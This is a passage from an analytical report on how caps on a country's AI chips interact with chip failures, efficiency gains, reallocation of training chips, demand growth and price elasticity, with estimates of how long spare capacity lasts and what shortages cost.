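Without replacement, the stock would shrink as chips failed. If 5% failed each year, 77% would remain after five years, and if 10% failed, 59% would. These rates are illustrative, and the real ones would depend on the chips' age, how hard operators ran them and whether spare parts were available.

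Efficiency gains would outpace losses of this size at first. Even at the low estimate of 1.5× a year, a stock that lost 10% of its chips annually would serve 1.35× as many tasks each year as the year before. If progress slowed to 1.1× a year, the same losses would cancel the gain.

Chip failures could also reduce capacity by more than the failed chips' own share. When dozens of linked chips run one large model together, a single failure can interrupt all of them. Operators who couldn't buy replacements would also need to hold some working chips as spares, which would reduce capacity further.

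### Moving training chips to inference

If a cap came with restrictions on training, operators could move chips from training and research to serving customers. The gain would be smaller for a whole country than for a leading AI company. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the main AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's operating AI capacity at the end of 2025. Other capacity was used by smaller AI companies and for recommendation systems for social media and ads.

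Suppose these five developers had 45% of a country's chips and used 60% of those for research and training, in line with the industry estimate Heim cited. Ending that work would free 27% of the country's chips for inference. If all the other chips already ran inference, total inference capacity would rise to about 1.4 times its previous level (100 ÷ 73).

A second estimate gives a similar result. Knight (2026), in *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment*, reports the two-thirds figure from Positron AI, which sells inference servers and so benefits from a high number. If the figure refers to chip time, moving the remaining third to inference would raise inference capacity to 1.5 times its current level. The gain for language models alone could be larger, because some of today's inference chips are used to recommend videos or choose ads.

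Most of these freed chips would be in the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone there and about 10% to China. A smaller country that mainly runs models trained elsewhere would have few training chips to move. For any country, moving chips is a one-off gain, and moving too many research chips would slow the search for further efficiency gains.

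### When efficiency weakens the cap

Efficiency gains postpone a shortage, but they also let the same chips do more of whatever the cap was meant to limit. If a government capped a rival's chips to restrict its military use of AI, a 3× efficiency gain could let the rival run three times as many military tasks.

Scher and colleagues see the same problem with training. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about 3× a year, so the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored shrinks at the same rate. Their limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year and to less than one chip after three. They want to restrict research partly because the limit would otherwise fall until every consumer computer needed monitoring, which might be impossible and would be very intrusive.

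More inference can be dangerous in itself if existing models are capable enough. Scher and colleagues say their proposal focuses on preventing dangerous training, and that governments would need more invasive controls on inference if a model could already cause catastrophic harm or do much of AI research on its own. If a model could do that research, a threefold efficiency gain would let a country run three times as many automated researchers on the same chips.

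Tadepalli therefore suggests that governments that want to slow AI progress could target efficiency. In his central estimate, reducing the efficiency return on research by about 6% would be enough to prevent a self-sustaining acceleration. That number is too uncertain to guide policy, but the approach conflicts with using efficiency to keep customers supplied. If a government cut its chip limit by two-thirds each year to offset annual efficiency gains of 3×, a limit of 50,000 chips would fall to about 1,900 after three years, and the efficiency gains would create no spare capacity.

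## How quickly growing demand would use up the slack

How long an efficiency gain delays a shortage depends on how fast demand grows. If demand doubles every year, a country that doubles the inference its existing chips can serve delays the shortage by a year. If demand grows 10× a year, the same efficiency gain delays it by less than four months.

### Capacity and demand in spring 2026

Epoch AI made the most detailed comparison of the two. It counted 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025, assumed that all of them sat in 72-chip racks running Kimi K2.6, and scaled up its calculation for a single rack. Together, the chips would produce 500 million to 20 billion output tokens per second, depending on input length, or 150,000 to 7 million tokens a month for every person on earth.

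Nobody measures demand directly, so Epoch AI used several proxies. The table converts them all to output tokens.

| Proxy | Output tokens per second | Assumed input per output token |
|---|---|---|
| Everything Google serves | about 130 million | 8 |
| Everything all providers serve, as estimated by the newsletter Exponential View | about 560 million | 8 |
| The world's programmers, if those who use AI daily used it as much as Meta's staff | about 200 million | 25 |
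| The same programmers, if they spent as much as Apple reportedly allows | about 4 billion | 25 |

Epoch AI's headline range for demand, 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second, comes entirely from its two estimates for programmers. Both start from 30 million software engineers worldwide and a 2025 survey in which 47% of developers used AI every day. The low estimate is based on Meta, whose 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 1 million output tokens per person per day. The high estimate is based on some Apple engineers, who may spend up to $300 a day, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6.

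The 4 billion estimate is very uncertain. Apple's figure is a spending limit for some engineers, and nobody has published how much of it they use. The same $300 would buy only about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, which would cut the estimate to around 800 million. Meta's figure may be too low for programmers because it averages them with employees who may hardly use AI. Neither figure is a good guide to AI use by programmers at small firms that watch their bills. The range also leaves out chatbots, search and every other use.

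Epoch AI compares demand calculated at one input length with capacity calculated at another when it says the Blackwell chips would struggle to serve all these programmers if each request had 128,000 input tokens. If Meta's requests had 128 input tokens for every output token, its 60 trillion tokens would contain about 180,000 output tokens per person per day. The world's programmers would then need about 30 million output tokens per second, well within the 500 million available. The Apple estimate would fall too, because long inputs would take more of the $300.

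### Where the spare capacity went

With short inputs, the chips could apparently serve about 36 times as many tokens as all providers did. Yet companies couldn't get enough chips that spring. Three corrections explain most of the gap, at least roughly:

- A rack probably produces about a quarter as many tokens from a model like GPT-5.5 as from Kimi K2.6.
- Leading AI companies use around 60% of their computing for research and development, which leaves 40% for customers.
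- The best public test results for Kimi models work out to about a sixth of the output per rack that Epoch AI assumes, or less.

Together these corrections divide capacity by 60 (4 × 2.5 × 6). But the GB200s and GB300s made up only about 40% of the world's AI arithmetic capacity, so counting every chip could multiply the total by up to 2.5. That leaves a surplus of about 1.5× instead of 36×. All of these corrections are imprecise. For instance, many of the tokens people use come from models smaller than Kimi K2.6, so dividing by four is too harsh for them. Still, a large calculated surplus is clearly compatible with a real shortage.

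The uncertainty is just as large for a single country. The Diffusion Rule's allocation of 50,000 H100-equivalents would have let a country hold about 21,900 B200s, enough to fill about 300 racks. That is about 0.3% of the world total, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. At Epoch AI's rate per rack, those chips could produce nearly 40 million output tokens per second with 25,000-token inputs.

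Suppose the country also had 1% of the world's software engineers (300,000 people), and 47% of them used AI daily. At Meta's rate they would need about 1.6 million output tokens per second, a small fraction of what the chips could produce. At Apple's limit they would need about 41 million, slightly more than the chips could produce, so the cap would already be binding.

### Two growth rates

Epoch AI found that the number of tokens was growing about 10× a year, both at Google and across all providers. Traffic through Google's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, has grown more slowly. Rijo reports that it rose from 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to over 10 billion, 16 billion, 22 billion and nearly 32 billion in the next four quarters, or about 4.5× in a year.

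Part of the difference may come from search, because Google's overall total includes the AI summaries above search results, and Google can increase those tokens by showing summaries more often. API customers pay for their tokens, so their traffic is better evidence of what people want. The periods also differ, since the 10× figure covers the year to spring 2026 and the API figures run to the autumn.

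Both rates measure tokens served, which cannot exceed what the chips can produce. If Google's customers had wanted eight times as many tokens and Google could supply only 4.5 times as many, the measured growth would still be 4.5×. Google said in July that it was short of supply, so demand for its API probably grew faster than traffic.

The same limitation weakens Epoch AI's conclusion that demand was outgrowing supply. Epoch AI compares the 10× growth in tokens with hardware capacity growing 3.4× a year, but the tokens it counts were ones that chips actually served. If better models and software multiply the hardware growth by about 3× a year, total supply grows about 10× a year, matching the growth in tokens. The growth figures alone are therefore consistent with either a shortage or a balanced market. Rising rents and Anthropic's quotas are much better evidence that demand was ahead of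 supply.

Demand may also slow down. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips manufacturers can make from 2025 through 2027 could supply as many working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees if they ran the best current models. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents at once. By comparison, the United States has around 100 million knowledge workers.

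Li and Bye also compared that supply with revenue. Leading AI developers' revenue has been growing fivefold a year, and at that rate would reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. If a fifth of the new computing served paying customers at current prices, those customers would have to spend $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Li and Bye conclude that a glut of agents is possible. Working hours are a crude measure of demand, because one programmer can keep many agents busy at once, but the comparison is a good reason not to assume that demand will grow 10× a year for long, since three years of such growth would multiply it by 1,000.

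### How long the slack lasts

A simple formula combines these growth rates with the efficiency gains. Suppose a cap starts to bind when a country's chips are just meeting demand.

- **S** is the one-off gain that operators can still make, such as 2 if they can double output.
- **d** is the yearly growth of demand.
- **e** is the yearly growth in the work each chip can do, thanks to better models and software.

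After *t* years, demand is d^*t* times its starting level and capacity is S × e^*t* times its starting level. The slack runs out when the two are equal:

**t = ln S ÷ ln(d ÷ e)**

If *e* is at least as large as *d*, the slack never runs out, because capacity keeps pace with demand. The table mostly uses the central estimate of *e*, which is about 3× a year based on price data, and the low estimate of 1.5×.

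| Demand growth per year (d) | Efficiency growth per year (e) | Time if S = 2 | Time if S = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 3× | about 7 months | about 14 months |
| 4.5× | 3× | about 20 months | about 41 months |
| 10× | 1.5× | about 4 months | about 9 months |
| 4.5× | 1.5× | about 8 months | about 15 months |
| 2.5× | 3× | never runs out | never runs out |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. They assume that every growth rate is constant, and nobody knows *d* or *e* well enough to pick a row with confidence.

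A one-off gain delays the shortage only briefly if demand grows much faster than efficiency. If demand grows 10× a year and efficiency 3×, raising the one-off gain from 2× to 4× delays the shortage by only seven more months. Delaying it for five years would take a one-off gain of about 400×, far more than operators have measured on any well-run fleet. If demand grew 4.5× a year instead, a gain of less than 8× would be enough.

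The formula also assumes that operators collect the whole one-off gain at once, but they need time to install new software, test smaller models and persuade owners to share idle chips. Suppose a 4× gain arrives steadily over two years, doubling capacity each year. Combined with the 3× a year from better models and software, capacity grows 6× a year during that time. The country runs short of capacity from the first day if demand grows 10× a year, but if demand grows 4.5× a year, capacity stays ahead and the slack still lasts the full 41 months.

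A shortage can be temporary. Suppose demand grows 10× in the first year, 4.5× in the second and 2.5× a year after that, while efficiency grows 3× a year and operators start with a 4× gain. Demand overtakes capacity during the second year. By the end of the third, demand is 113 times its starting level, and operators have enough capacity to serve 108 times that level. Capacity catches up early in the fourth year because efficiency is now growing faster than demand.

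### What a token count mixes together

The rows with 10× demand growth mix two units, but the formula works only if *d* and *e* use the same one. The 10× counts tokens, while the 3× counts tasks because it comes from the cost of completing a benchmark.

The mismatch can mislead. For example, a service might produce 1 billion tokens a day with a large model, then move half of its work to a small one. The small model uses a fifth as much chip time per token but needs three times as many tokens per task.

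| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 100 | 100 | none |
| Tokens per day | 1 billion | 2 billion | 2× |
| Chip time | 100 | 80 | 0.8× |

The number of tasks requested has not changed, and the service needs fewer chips. Counting tasks throughout gives the right answer (*d* = 1, *e* = 1.25), and so does counting tokens throughout (*d* = 2, *e* = 2.5). If an analyst measured demand in tokens but efficiency in tasks (*d* = 2, *e* = 1.25), the formula would wrongly show demand outgrowing capacity.

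Real traffic contains many tokens from small models. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes customers' requests to hundreds of models, and matched each token with the benchmark score of the model that handled it. In December 2025 the best available model scored above 0.7 on their index, but the median token came from a model that scored 0.44, and the score at the 90th percentile was about 0.6. On average, programmers used the strongest models and people who wanted translations used the weakest.

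Cached input also inflates token counts. SemiAnalysis reports that long sessions with coding agents now dominate traffic. Suppose a user sends an agent request with 88,000 input tokens, 95% of them already cached, instead of a chat request with 8,000 new ones. The input token count rises 11×, but the chips process only about half as many new input tokens. Decode does get slower, though.

If tokens per task are rising, demand for tasks is growing more slowly than 10× a year. If tokens per task had tripled in a year while people kept asking for the same things, demand for tasks would have grown only 3.3×. With *e* at 3×, demand would then take more than six years to use up a doubling of output, instead of seven months. That estimate is too optimistic if people use the extra tokens for harder jobs, as many users of coding agents surely do when they have an agent write a whole program instead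 of asking about one line of code.

Measuring chip time avoids some of these problems. The ratio d ÷ e is the yearly growth in the chip time a country needs, so an analyst who could measure that growth wouldn't need to count tokens or tasks. Revenue is a rough substitute. If providers charged a constant price per hour of chip time, fivefold revenue growth would mean fivefold growth in chip time, and demand would use up a doubling of output in about five months. But H200 rents roughly doubled between April and November 2026. If higher prices accounted for a factor of two in the revenue growth, chip time grew 2.5×, and the doubling would last nine months.

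Growth in spending on computing implies a similar timescale. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Demand growing at those rates would use up a doubling of capacity in six to eight months. Both figures include research, and they overstate growth for a whole country because Epoch AI finds that these two companies have been adding computing faster than the rest of the world. Still, they suggest that the seven-month case in the table is plausible for the fastest-growing providers, despite its mixed units.

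### Cheaper inference invites more use

Efficiency gains can also raise demand, which economists call the rebound effect. When serving gets cheaper, providers can cut prices, and customers find uses that weren't worth paying for before.

On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80% and the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, three weeks after launching them. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI credited more efficient serving, though the company was also under pressure from cheap Chinese models. OpenAI wrote that the new prices make high-volume work economical "at much greater scale". It reported that faster kernels cut serving costs by 20% and that token generation improved by more than 15%. Together, these gains make serving about 1.4 times as efficient, but Luna's price fell by a factor of five, so OpenAI must have found other savings, accepted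 a lower margin, or both.

The size of the rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose efficiency triples and providers cut prices to a third:

- With an elasticity of 0.5, demand rises 1.7×, and the country needs about 42% less chip time than before.
- With an elasticity of 1, demand rises 3×, and the rebound cancels the whole saving.
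- With an elasticity of 1.5, demand rises 5.2×, and the country needs 1.7× as much chip time as before.

The last case is the Jevons paradox, in which a more efficient technology ends up using more of a resource.

Demirer and colleagues made the most careful estimate. Several companies often sell the same open model through OpenRouter at different prices, so the researchers used 32,539 daily observations to see how each company's token sales changed with its price. A simple comparison across models gave an elasticity of 0.55, which is too low because better models tend to cost more and attract more users. Comparing sellers of the same model on the same day gave 1.11.

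The elasticity of 1.11 is probably too high for demand as a whole. A customer who switches to a cheaper seller of the same model raises that seller's sales without using any more tokens. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheap sellers automatically. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that the Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run. They say the effect could be larger over several years, since companies need time to build products around cheaper models. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, by whoisnnamdi, also uses OpenRouter data and finds an elasticity of almost exactly one, with price explaining only 18% of the variation in a model's token volume.

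Many customers seem reluctant to change models to save money. The investor Tunguz (2025) notes that open models cost 10 to 100 times less than closed ones, yet their share of OpenRouter's tokens stayed around 22 to 25% for most of 2025. This is weak evidence about rebound, though, because a company that won't switch models might still use far more of the one it already uses if the price fell.

A promotion on OpenRouter provided a better test. From July 27 to August 14, OpenAI offered a 50% discount on Terra and Luna there, on top of its general price cuts, so for most of the promotion customers paid 60% less than the original price for Terra and 90% less for Luna. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 5.6× for Terra and 13.8× for Luna, compared with 1.1× for Sol, which stayed at full price. Taken at face value, these figures imply elasticities of about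 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna.

But most of those tokens replaced use of other models. Terra and Luna's combined share of OpenRouter's traffic rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, and about three quarters of that gain was share lost by OpenAI's competitors. Because the two models' share rose about 11-fold and their tokens less than 14-fold, OpenRouter's total traffic can't have grown by much more than a third. Some of that growth would have happened anyway.

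Adoption may matter more than the immediate response to price. In the six days after the promotion ended, customers used 1.38× as many Terra and Luna tokens per day as during it, even though the price had just doubled. Only about a third of the customers who had tried the models were still using them, so those who stayed must have been heavy users. Six days is a very short period, and both models were new and growing, but the result fits the suggestion that low prices lead companies to form habits that outlast the discount.

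The table's token growth rates of 10× and 4.5× already include some rebound, because prices were falling when researchers measured them, so adding more would count it twice. The rows where efficiency growth drops to 1.5× may be too pessimistic, because slower efficiency gains would make prices fall more slowly, and demand would then grow more slowly too. With an elasticity of exactly 1, halving efficiency growth would also halve demand growth, from 10× to 5×, and the slack would last seven months either way.

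Rebound mostly matters before the slack runs out. Once a country has more demand than its chips can serve, prices reflect scarcity more than cost. The extra capacity from a new efficiency gain then goes to people who were already willing to pay, and the price falls only enough to keep the chips busy.

### What unmet demand costs

When the slack runs out, some requests go unserved, but their number is a poor measure of the economic loss. If operators sell chip time to the highest bidder, the price rises until demand matches capacity, and users drop their least valuable uses first. A company might stop generating ten versions of every advertisement long before it gives up its coding agent.

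Suppose the elasticity is 1, the price initially equals the cost of serving, and the country can serve only half of what people would have bought. The price then doubles. The uses that people drop are worth between one and two times the old price, about 1.39 times on average. Serving them would have cost the old price, so the net loss is 0.39 times the old price for each unit dropped. Half of the units are dropped, so the total loss is about 19% of what users would have spent without the cap.

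The table gives the loss for other shortages and for less flexible demand.

| Share of demand unmet | Loss with an elasticity of 1 | Loss with an elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% of uncapped spending | 1.1% |
| 50% | 19% | 50% |
| 90% | 140% | 810% |

The loss is very small for a small shortage but rises steeply as the shortage grows, so growth rates affect the loss even more than they affect the date when the slack runs out. With an elasticity of 1 and efficiency growing 3× a year, a country whose demand grows 10× a year would be losing about 50% of uncapped spending one year after the slack ran out. If its demand grew 4.5× a year, the loss would be about 7%.

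These losses exclude the extra money that users pay for the tokens they still get. That money goes from users to the owners of the chips, so the country as a whole loses it only if the owners are foreign.

Market prices are also an imperfect guide to which uses matter. Demirer and colleagues found that OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimization, $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. The low price for legal work presumably understates its value to lawyers, who may have found that cheap models do the job and might pay far more if they had to. Cheap models also need less chip time, so translation customers could easily outbid customers who pay more per token but occupy a chip for much longer.

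The loss would be larger if operators rationed by quota instead of price. A quota can block an urgent job from a hospital that has used up its weekly allowance while letting a hobbyist's experiment through. But even a perfect auction favors the people who can pay most, who may not be those with the greatest need, and it would price out some of the cheap experiments through which companies discover valuable uses.

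A country without a cap might be short of chips too. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022, but the amount sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5× a year since 2024, so growth in the total may slow toward that rate. If an uncapped country's chips grew 2.5× a year and their efficiency 3×, its inference capacity would grow 7.5× a year. If demand grew 10×, it could serve 75% of demand after a year that began with no slack, while a capped country could serve 30%. The uncapped country would lose about 4% of what users would have spent with enough chips and the capped one about 50%, and the cap would be responsible only for the difference.
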